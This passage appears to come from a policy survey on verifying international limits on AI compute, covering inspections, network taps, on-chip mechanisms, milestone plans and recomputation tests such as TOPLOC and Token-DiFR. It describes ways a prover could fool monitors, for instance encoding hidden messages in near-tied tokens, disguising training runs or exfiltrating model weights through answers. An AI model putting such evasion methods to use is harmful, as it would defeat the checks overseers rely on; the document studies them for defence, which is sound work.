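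| Recomputation | — | Medium | — | Forgeable without further tests | — | TRL 2–3 | Baker and colleagues: tests that expose forged code and data |
| Bandwidth limits between chips | — | High in network equipment, Medium in chips | High, within data centre monitoring | — | — | TRL 4–6 outside chips, 1 inside | Ansari: a limit that stops frontier training but allows other computing |

Some of the sharpest contrasts in the table arise because the studies rated different things, not because they disagree. Scher and Thiergart rate location tracking High, while Barnett and colleagues rate it Low, and Aaron Scher is an author of both studies. Scher and Thiergart asked how hard it would be to make chips answer timed signals from servers around the world, which is fairly straightforward, though they add that it isn't clear whether today's chips could protect the secret keys that identify them. Barnett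 and colleagues considered a version that relies on secure hardware and asked how developed it already is.

Scher and Thiergart also rate the chip registry High, while Krawec rates it Low. Nobody doubts that engineers can build the database, but Krawec objects that no authority can compel anyone to submit entries. Scher and Thiergart avoid this problem by assuming strong political will. Governments already negotiating a treaty could reasonably use the High rating, but a researcher choosing a project for next year would do better with Krawec's.

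Krawec's rating of High for the public database means that somebody could start on it soon, not that it would detect cheating. Baker and colleagues treat open-source information as a less robust supplement to their six layers, because it reveals little about what is running on a chip.

### Inspectors in place of immature technology

Experts agree mainly that access can make up for technology that isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart argue this in the most detail, and their argument is strongest for keeping track of chips. Each state declares its data centres and registers the AI chips in them. Inspectors visit and check a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone removes chips between visits, while inspectors at the factories count new ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

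The sample can be quite small. If a fraction q of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 1% of the chips missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance, whether the site holds 50,000 chips or 500,000.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a genuine chip. Scher and Thiergart note that a determined adversary could defeat basic serial numbers, and a host could put a dummy board with a copied number in an empty slot. Inspectors would have to test the sampled chips, or the chips would need an identity that the host can't forge. The low-tech approach therefore still needs some technology, though much less than continuous remote tracking.

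Inspectors can also find out what chips are doing, but this requires much more intrusive access, such as reading the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart rate this option Medium and acknowledge the danger to trade secrets. They suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home countries.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The host runs its usual approved jobs while inspectors confirm what is running and record measurements such as power use and network traffic. The inspectors train a classifier on these records, then leave, returning to look at the code if the readings change. Scher and Thiergart rate this High, compared with Medium for judging workloads by power use alone, because the classifier learns from the same machines and software that it will monitor. The inspectors still have to be sure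 that the code they saw was the code that was running.

The easiest claim to check is that chips are switched off. Scher and Thiergart imagine AI chips stacked on a table instead of mounted in server racks, which a camera could confirm without revealing secrets. Negotiators who can't yet verify how chips are used could ask for some of them to sit idle, though the owners would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

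But inspections can't replace every kind of technology. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run. They also note that a state must consent to an inspection and may use the delay to conceal a violation. Ansari adds that inspections are labour-intensive and don't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras would help with the monitoring if the host accepted them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise describes human-led audits as requiring some access and trust. Rivals are likely to have little trust in each other, so the value of a High rating for inspections depends on the access that treaty negotiators obtain.

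### How far to rely on the chip itself

On-chip mechanisms are attractive because they monitor a chip's work directly, which could leave the smallest margin of error. Wasil and colleagues think chips that report on themselves could greatly strengthen inspections. Ansari considers on-chip metering one of four research priorities because most treaty proposals limit computation, which must therefore be measured.

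Baker and colleagues make the fullest case against relying on these features soon. The same chip would have to run the AI work and verify it, so every security improvement might slow the chip or delay its release. They also found that such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

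Hardware flaws are also expensive to correct, because engineers often can't repair them after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues accept that today's on-chip features might prove secure enough. They note that iPhones were once easy to "jailbreak", or free from Apple's restrictions, but that publicly known methods now work only on phones without recent updates. To improve on-chip features, six of their 18 interviewees favoured hardware security modules, which are separate areas of a chip reserved for security functions. One of the six also said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they had obtained. The two opinions are compatible, since a separate module can improve security and still be inadequate against a state.

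Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest would reuse the performance counters already in chips such as the H100. It would be the weakest, because the host can reach the counters through the firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging. A second design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, which provides redundancy but leaves each block physically exposed. The third puts a separate guard processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that responds to tampering. The guard processor is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip's communications.

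Researchers classify the guard processor, usually called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), in different ways, which complicates the debate. Ansari discusses it as a form of on-chip metering, Barnett and colleagues count it among hardware-enabled mechanisms, and Baker and colleagues treat it as an off-chip network tap. Ansari's position is closer to that of Baker and colleagues than these labels suggest. Ansari recommends the enclosed guard processor for international verification and would keep the reused counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. Baker and colleagues also want to separate the verifying hardware from the hardware that does the work.

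Experts still differ over what to fund first. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats hardware-enabled mechanisms as an urgent priority, because engineers have to develop them before governments need them. Ansari also argues for haste, because governments can impose new features more easily while only a few companies make advanced chips. By contrast, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends a system that verifiers could quickly retrofit to existing data centres. It also aims to identify where researchers agree and disagree about goals, threats and technical approaches, which suggests that these questions were still unsettled in June 2026.

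An early treaty would have to rely on retrofits, but postponing all work on new chips would force a later treaty to rely on them too. It is probably sensible to fund both retrofits and new chips.

### Power meters and bandwidth limits

The studies also disagree about monitoring data centres from outside the chip. Barnett and colleagues rate this High, but their category combines kill switches, bandwidth limits and workload classification. Scher and Thiergart had been less confident about classification because they thought a state could disguise training by running it less efficiently, and could afford the extra cost of perhaps 20%.

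Baker and colleagues' check on power use requires a good estimate of how efficiently the declared jobs could have run. If the estimate for a 100,000-chip cluster is uncertain by 10%, a secret job could use roughly 10,000 chips' worth of power without looking suspicious. A job of that size is well within what Baker and colleagues call large-scale. The estimate can be too imprecise for a treaty even when the power meter is accurate and commercially mature.

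Bandwidth limits avoid some of this by making large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of about 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else. That connection could carry the text a finished model produces, but not the much larger updates chips exchange during training. They rate the limit High when it uses ordinary networking equipment that inspectors can see, and Medium when manufacturers build it into the chips.

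Ansari puts the built-in bandwidth limit at TRL 1. No such chips exist, and nobody has worked out what limit would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing. Changes in training methods could also make even a fully developed limit less useful, because developers might no longer need the bandwidth. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one run synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes.

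### How much weight the ratings can bear

Agreement among these six studies is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent teams would be. Peter Barnett worked on both *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, and Scher worked on two of the studies. Scher and Thiergart thank Barnett, Mauricio Baker and Lennart Heim for discussion or feedback, and cite Baker's then unpublished report, which Heim co-wrote. Ansari used several of the earlier studies as sources. Such ties are normal in a small field, but they may lead researchers to share blind spots.

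The expert interviews don't solve this problem. The eighteen interviewees cover so many specialities that only a few have expertise on any one technical question, and Baker and colleagues report individual remarks, not how opinion divided. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart say how many experts they consulted.

The pessimistic ratings deserve more confidence than the optimistic ones. If Barnett and colleagues rate a device Low because there is no prototype, anyone can refute the rating by pointing to one. But a High rating for a security device includes a prediction that no capable state will find a way around it, which a literature review can't establish. None of the scales has separate scores for the CNAS adversary settings, although Ansari rates a few mechanisms differently for cooperative and hostile hosts.

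Both pessimistic and optimistic ratings can go out of date. Ansari gives confidential computing a lower rating partly because it didn't support work spread across many AI chips. That limitation comes from an earlier paper, which also reported that Nvidia planned to remove it, so one product release could change that rating. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that it might be very difficult to build mechanisms that resist highly capable AI, so a device that seemed adequate against human attackers may need to be reassessed.

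The lists of missing capabilities may be more useful than the grades. For network taps, Baker and colleagues want a method that uses the traffic between a cluster's chips to verify that the cluster ran only the work its owner declared. For recomputation, they want tests that detect code and data designed to fool the check. Engineers can attempt both tasks now, before governments agree on a treaty, and others can try to break the results.

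## Proposed sequences of milestones

Since 2025, several groups have proposed an order for building the missing verification capabilities. Some would begin by finding the chips and sending in inspectors, some by fitting recording equipment to data centres, and some by auditing how AI companies use their own computers. The plans tend to describe their stages in more detail than the criteria for completing them, so a government that adopted one would often have to decide for itself how well a stage must work before the next begins.

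### Beginning with chips and inspectors

The MIRI draft treaty could start before anyone has finished the instruments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs. They suggest banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Verification would proceed roughly as follows:

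1. Intelligence and police agencies locate existing chips, using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Meanwhile the coalition tracks new chips as they leave the factories.
2. Owners move their chips into monitored facilities. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s together anywhere else, which was about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025.
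3. Inspectors receive continuing physical access to the chips and establish whether they are running existing models or training new ones.
4. Engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which would allow more uses of the chips with fewer intrusive inspections.

The 16-chip limit indicates roughly how complete the search for chips has to be. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 operations, so a single group of this size outside the monitored facilities poses little threat. It could reach 10^22 in about two weeks, though, so the approval rule would be hard to enforce on small groups of chips. If a hundred such groups could train one model together over the internet without losing efficiency, they would also reach 10^24 in two weeks. The search would then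 have to detect 1,600 missing chips spread across a hundred buildings.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, as a partial backup in case some chips stay hidden. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which is few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that the permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

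If on-chip mechanisms never become secure enough, the inspectors stay and the owners can use their chips for fewer purposes. If the coalition catches a state cheating, it can move from diplomacy to sanctions and eventually to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues believe the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they expect advances in AI to make it less effective.

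### Beginning with a record of the work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying much more on equipment. It calls for narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres, together with a mutually verified data centre. Neither is much use alone, because the mutually verified centre could examine only the records the prover chose to bring, and the hardware would give the verifier only fingerprints of data it is not allowed to see.

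Harack and colleagues made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. They emphasise confidential checks because of the last two assumptions, since inspectors would not be allowed to read the code in many of these data centres.

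Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of data centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. If that effort fell short, governments could still agree to pool AI resources, which Harack and colleagues consider verifiable already, or to share knowledge of AI risks, which they consider verifiable if the sender can tolerate some danger of misuse. Both are much weaker than a limit on training, so they would be poor substitutes for a compute treaty.

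Naci Cankaya of MIRI has worked out what the equipment would do in more detail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft, and Cankaya invites specialists to point out what is wrong with it. The system would follow each piece of work through five steps:

1. **Capture.** A user's request reaches the AI servers over the "frontend" network, which connects them to the outside world, and the answer returns the same way. A network tap on the link sees all of this as an undifferentiated stream of bytes.
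2. **Commitment.** The tap computes hash commitments for groups of data packets and sends out only those. The fibre splits, so both sides receive identical hashes. The prover recomputes them to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else, keeps the full data, and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of traffic contained.
3. **Challenge.** At some later date the verifier chooses hashes at random and sends its choice, over a one-way link, to an isolated audit room in the prover's own facility. The prover has to supply the matching data and the details needed to repeat the work.
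4. **Recomputation.** Each side has its own trusted computers in the room. These check the data against the hashes and the manifest, run the work again, and test whether it was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model.
5. **Release.** The two sets of computers compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. When nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed.

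Both sides record when the hashes arrive. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.

Cankaya's audit room does the same job as the mutually verified data centre, but it doesn't require a computer that both sides trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. With the audit room, both sides need to inspect only the parts that contain no digital logic, such as fibre splitters, one-way links and enclosures.

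The system also has explicit rules for failure. If the prover can't produce the challenged data, or the data don't match the hash, the prover has failed. If the repeated work gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration, secret work or a technical fault, and the parties investigate. If the two sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the room, and the parties also investigate. A malicious device could still leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, so the parties would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

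Cankaya leaves open how an investigation would proceed, regarding it as partly a political question. This gap matters because accepting every mismatch as a malfunction would give cheaters a ready excuse, while treating every mismatch as cheating would let ordinary bugs wreck the treaty. Before relying on the system, the parties would need to know how often it raises false alarms on honest work and agree on who examines the equipment after an alarm.

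### What the inspectors are for

Random sampling makes Cankaya's approach practical, by the same arithmetic as inspectors' spot checks on chips. If one record in a thousand is challenged, a prover with 3,000 false records has a 95% chance of being caught. A prover could still hide a few thousand illicit answers, but probably not a large training run. This assumes that false records fail when the computers rerun them.

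Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, which stays honest, according to a result from cryptography, if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain. A state that expected a decisive lead in AI might put G so high that no penalty would outweigh it, and sampling alone would not deter that state. It might still warn the others in time.

The calculation also depends on Cankaya's assumption that the AI servers can communicate only over the tapped link. A single hidden cable would break that assumption, and all the hashes would still match. The design therefore includes guards or cameras, sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals, and random inspections of the wiring.

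Even the plan that relies most on instruments needs inspectors before its first reading can be trusted. The plans differ mainly in what the inspectors check. In the MIRI draft they check what the chips are doing, whereas in Cankaya's plan they check cables, seals and doors while the equipment examines the chips' work.

The case for inspecting the work directly is that it could start sooner and wouldn't depend on instruments that a state may have learned to fool. Cankaya argues that human inspection threatens secrets and doesn't scale, because even sparse sampling would mean screening millions of pieces of work a day. Cankaya also thinks that coarse measurements, such as the total size of a training run, reveal too little about rules like "run only approved models". A treaty that only limits training size could probably begin with inspectors, but one that regulates how people use each model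 would have to wait for the instruments.

### Existing chips or new ones

Cankaya and the MIRI draft come from the same team but make different recommendations about AI chips. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop on-chip mechanisms. Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise work on general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rivals could both trust. This is partly because Cankaya wants a system that states can deploy in weeks or months, and partly because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip hasn't been sabotaged. Researchers have made a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

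Retrofits may also be cheap. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the traffic inside a data centre would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the centre's total cost, but that verifiers would probably have to introduce them in phases and sample the traffic.

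The argument for new chips is that with a retrofit, the verifier has to infer from outside what the servers are computing. Cankaya's default is to tap only the frontend network, because traffic on the "backend" network, which connects the AI servers to one another, is much heavier and very sensitive to delay. The verifier then has to be able to explain almost everything that leaves the servers by recomputing it from what went in. But a frontend link also carries traffic unrelated to running a model, such as file transfers and maintenance sessions, and Cankaya asks readers how feasible it is to explain all of it.

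The main question seems to be whether engineers can make outgoing traffic fully reproducible. If they can, existing chips may be good enough for quite demanding rules. Otherwise, someone could hide a secret job in the traffic that can't be reproduced, and a monitor closer to the processor would be worth the long wait.

### Inference first, training later

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. It presents the deal, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Plan A also makes all AI research public, which would ease some of the worry about secrets.

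The verification supplement to Plan A has a clear order. Verifiers would first make sure that monitored data centres run only inference, and would learn to verify permitted training afterwards. In the inference stage, several measures would each make training harder:

- Engineers remove the backend network, which large training runs use to exchange updates.
- They cap the speed of the frontend network, which could otherwise take over the same job. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day to send, at one byte per parameter. Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds.
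- They periodically wipe the memory of each rack of chips and reload only approved models, so that a rack can't gradually accumulate what it has learned.
- Verifiers tap the remaining traffic and rerun a sample of it with the approved model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, might eventually do this with less exposure of secrets, but they are still very expensive.

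These measures partly compensate for one another's weaknesses. If the replay system isn't ready, the speed cap and the wipes would still slow training. If developers learn to train with very little communication, the cap becomes less effective and the wipes matter more.

The estimates for hidden chips suggest that this stage is passed once the measures make monitored chips about a thousand times worse at training. On the supplement's optimistic estimate, about 0.1% of the world's compute would stay outside monitoring. A cheat would then do about as well with the hidden chips as with the monitored ones, so making the monitored chips even worse would gain little. If far more chips are hidden, a smaller reduction is enough to reach that point, and further effort should go into finding the hidden chips.

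The claim that is harder to verify comes first because a treaty that allowed limited training would also require the verifier to account for nearly all of a cluster's time. Otherwise a state could declare a small run and conduct a large one next to it. Verified training adds the problem of checking the permitted run, so it makes sense to tackle it second.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that work on this approach is useful but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. Inference-only checks suit a coordinated pause on training. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. If governments are willing to limit training but not to stop it, researchers who had worked only on verifying inference would have little to offer them.

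Inference can also contribute to training elsewhere. A monitored cluster could run only an approved model for months to produce high-quality answers, and a much smaller hidden cluster could train another model on them. Verifiers would need some control over where large volumes of output go, or a very low limit on hidden chips.

A list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A* includes building the capacity to retrofit data centres for inference-only use, which is described as partly in progress. According to *Fides*, an open-source testbed for the plan, Amodo graded six of the 17 engineering workstreams as not started.

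### Shutting data centres or running them under partial checks

If governments signed a treaty before the verification tools were ready, they would have to decide what to do with the chips in the meantime. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen.

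A shutdown would make verification easier, because idle chips are easy to check and attacks on a network tap don't matter when there is no traffic. The owners of the chips would also bear the cost of delay, which would give them a strong reason to help finish the verification tools.

While data centres were closed, businesses and public services that depend on AI would lose access to it, and governments that foresee this may refuse to sign the agreement. Those that did sign would face heavy pressure to reopen data centres with whatever checks were available, which may be worse than planning for partial checks from the start.

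The MIRI draft tries to avoid the choice by preserving current AI services under inspection. How much it can preserve depends on how many sites inspectors can cover and how closely site owners let them look. Partial checks are reasonable if everyone knows which violations they would miss and any cheating that remains possible would be too small or slow to matter. Engineers can estimate how long a forbidden run would take under a speed cap with regular wipes, but they can't say much when they have only a power meter and a promise of compliance.

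A sensible compromise would be to reopen data centres one at a time. Each site would stay off until its backend cables were removed, its links were capped and its taps were working, and could then run inference. If a later check failed, the site would be shut down again until the parties had found the cause. This gives each stage a fallback that inspectors can verify, but it would favour countries with newer or more uniform data centres, and negotiators would argue about that.

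### Beginning with company accounts

The most recent plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), can start without a treaty. It proposes that AI companies account for their computing much as they account for their money. Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, published it in November.

A company would first log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip, the model and the hours used. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. Then it would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

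Once the accounts are reliable, companies or governments can use them to slow AI development. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement.

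The classification has to come before the audit, because an auditor can't check a category that nobody has defined. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still slows progress when companies reword their projects to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that advances capabilities. If auditors find the categories too hard to apply, they propose to stop exempting narrow safety work or product development. In the extreme case, everything an AI company does would count as capabilities work, which would be easy to audit but would leave companies no compute for safety research.

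Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. No trial has produced that number, and its importance depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%.

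Even the larger error may be tolerable for their purpose, because a fall from 66% to near 20% would still be very large. The same error would be too large for a treaty that bans certain training runs altogether, because 6% of a 100,000-chip fleet is 6,000 chips, enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use.

### At home first, or between rivals

There is a strong case for putting company accounts of compute early in the sequence, because many other rules depend on them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's task much as a treaty verifier would, into checking declared compute and ruling out hidden compute. Almost any restriction fails without both, though Lifland makes an exception for shutting off the chips entirely. A rule that companies must wait before using a new model internally, for example,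 fails if they can run it on machines that the auditor doesn't know about.

A single government can also require such accounts by law. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move them into financial filings or regulations with serious penalties for lying. They expect later rules to be quicker to write if companies have already built and tested the accounting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also orders its domestic options from simple to difficult. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference.

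The main objection is that a domestic audit doesn't test verification against the kind of opponent an international agreement could face. An American auditor can call on American courts if a company refuses to cooperate. In Cankaya's worst case, the prover is a government that acts together with all its companies and controls the courts, the logs and the building. A method that works well on companies at home could therefore make negotiators overconfident in it.

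Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. This is a reason not to keep a strict domestic cap for long without an agreement, but it is not much of a reason to delay the accounting, because a company can measure how it uses its chips without giving up any of them. It is probably best to start the accounting at home now, treat the results as engineering experience, and test the equipment separately against people playing the role of a hostile state.

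### Which milestones block others

The plans start from different points but share many dependencies. More milestones depend on finding the chips than on any other task, and the instruments can't find them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, proposes recording the traffic of AI clusters as evidence for later checks of whether declared work was correct and permitted, but it does not cover undeclared compute.

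Engineers and officials can draft definitions, make AI work reproducible and build audit rooms without waiting for the chip count or for any government to sign the agreement. In the table, a dash marks work that can begin before any other milestone is reached.

| | Milestone | Needs first | What it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreed definitions of permitted and forbidden work | — | Audits, and any judgement that work complied |
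| 2 | Company logs and outside audits | 1 | Domestic caps on capabilities work |
| 3 | Access rights for inspectors | — | The chip count and control of sites |
| 4 | A nearly complete count of chips, old and new | 3 | Any claim about a whole country |
| 5 | Physical control of declared sites, with no untapped cables | 3 | Trust in what the taps record |
| 6 | Taps that capture all relevant traffic and commit to it | 5 | Challenges to past work |
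| 7 | AI work that gives matching results when rerun | — | Recomputation |
| 8 | A confidential place for checks that both sides accept | — | Any check that uses the prover's secrets |
| 9 | Recomputation of random samples | 6, 7, 8 | Detailed checks on declared work |
| 10 | A measured false-alarm rate and an agreed way to investigate | 9, in trials | Accusations that other states will believe |
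| 11 | Inference-only operation across a country | 1, 4, 9, 10 | Reopening data centres under full checks |
| 12 | Verified limits on training | 11, and approved training methods | A treaty that lets some training continue |
| 13 | Secure on-chip mechanisms | New chips | Fewer inspections, but none of the earlier stages |

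## Laboratory tests of recomputation

Recomputation is central to several of the plans because it tests whether a declaration is true, which neither a power meter nor a hash commitment can do alone. If a trusted machine runs the same model on the same input and gets the same output, the prover's declaration about that job is probably true.

Rerunning work also makes other checks more accurate. Baker and colleagues worry that a prover could overstate how much computing a declared job needed and use the spare capacity for a secret one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) proposes that the verifier rerun the declared job on its own hardware and measure the energy it uses. Differences between the verifier's and the prover's chips, firmware and cooling would still leave a small error.

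Since 2025, researchers have tested recomputation on real AI chips with good results. But they mostly used models much smaller than the leading ones, and the people who built each detector usually also designed the cheating methods it was tested against.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip does many additions in parallel, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

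The differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects those that follow. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

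A verifier who accepts approximate matches therefore makes some cheating deniable. The prover can choose between nearly tied tokens to encode a hidden message, perhaps the results of a secret job, and blame rounding if the verifier notices. It can also add an undeclared request to a batch and give the same excuse.

### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

One solution is to compare numbers that rounding barely affects. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest values in the model's last internal layer, because rounding errors mostly affect the small ones. The provider records the 128 largest values once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier later runs the prompt and answer through the same model and compares the values. This check is much faster than generating the answer, because the chip can process all the tokens at once.

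Ong and colleagues tested three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters on Nvidia A100 data centre chips and RTX 4090 gaming cards. In some tests, one type of chip generated the answer and the other checked it. They counted how many of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs never had more than 28 mismatches, and the limit for passing was 38. Secretly altered prompts caused at least 67 mismatches, and substituting a different model caused at least 125.

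TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but its developers had set the limits after looking at some of the same honest runs, so the lack of false alarms is less impressive. It was also fast. On a 13-billion-parameter model, fingerprinting added about a quarter of a millisecond per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

TOPLOC is meant for customers who suspect that a provider isn't delivering the service it promised, and it has a serious gap as a treaty tool. A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the declared model and pass. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a cheap model writes the answer and the declared model is used only to produce the fingerprints. They also expect slight fine-tuning of a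 model to be hard to detect.

### Checking each choice of token

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this gap with Token-DiFR, which checks how the model chose each token. Models normally choose partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, and a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same ones. In the sampling method they tested, the software adds a random amount to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. The verifier repeats this and calculates

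d = (total for the verifier's token) − (total for the prover's token).

If the two tokens are the same, d is zero. A small positive d could be due to rounding, while a large one suggests that the prover ran something else. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

The researchers tested two 8-billion-parameter models and one 30-billion-parameter model on A100 and H200 chips, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to distinguish honest runs almost perfectly from runs of a cheaper 4-bit version of the model. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier pays perhaps a few dollars per million tokens.

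Mixed hardware made the test less sensitive. With the 30-billion-parameter model, honest runs on A100s and H200s differed enough to mask the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in the randomness setting. Detection improved when the verifier used the same chip type and software setup as the provider.

The researchers also excluded one popular software package from their main honest sample for this model, because its differences were about as large as those from the 8-bit shortcut. Treaty negotiators would likewise have to choose between accepting the package, which would make cheating harder to detect, and rejecting it, which would force some honest operators to change their software.

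Karvonen and colleagues tried one adaptive attack. They adjusted the randomness setting of a cheaper model until it passed a simpler statistical test, and Token-DiFR still detected it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, which the defenders devised themselves. They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up inference by having a small model draft tokens for a large one to check.

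### How much information could still leak

A detector that catches every known trick may still miss a new one, so Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated the most information that any trick could get past the verifier. If the verifier would accept any of m tokens at some point in an answer, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ m bits, which is one bit for two tokens and zero if only one is acceptable. Adding up these amounts gives a limit that holds for any code the cheater uses, even if the recipient of the message knows the seed.

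The tests covered 500 ordinary chat prompts and four models of up to about 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, hidden messages could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity, which would make stealing a model through its answers at least 200 times slower. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%).

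A terabyte in 200 days is still 5 gigabytes a day. That may be slow enough to protect a large model, but the main findings of a secret experiment could fit in a few kilobytes. A state could also choose its own prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker might find ones that produce unusually many near-ties.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a more capable attacker, who knows the seed and alters tokens only where there is a near-tie. Their monitor, which accumulates weak evidence over many answers, detected this attacker in some settings but missed some of the slower leaks. They also tried raising an alarm at the first token that the method of Rinberg and colleagues classed as dangerous, but this produced false alarms on nearly all honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately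 left open how to combine evidence from different tokens, so this result doesn't refute their limit. It does show that scoring single tokens well is far from enough to produce an alarm that a government could act on.

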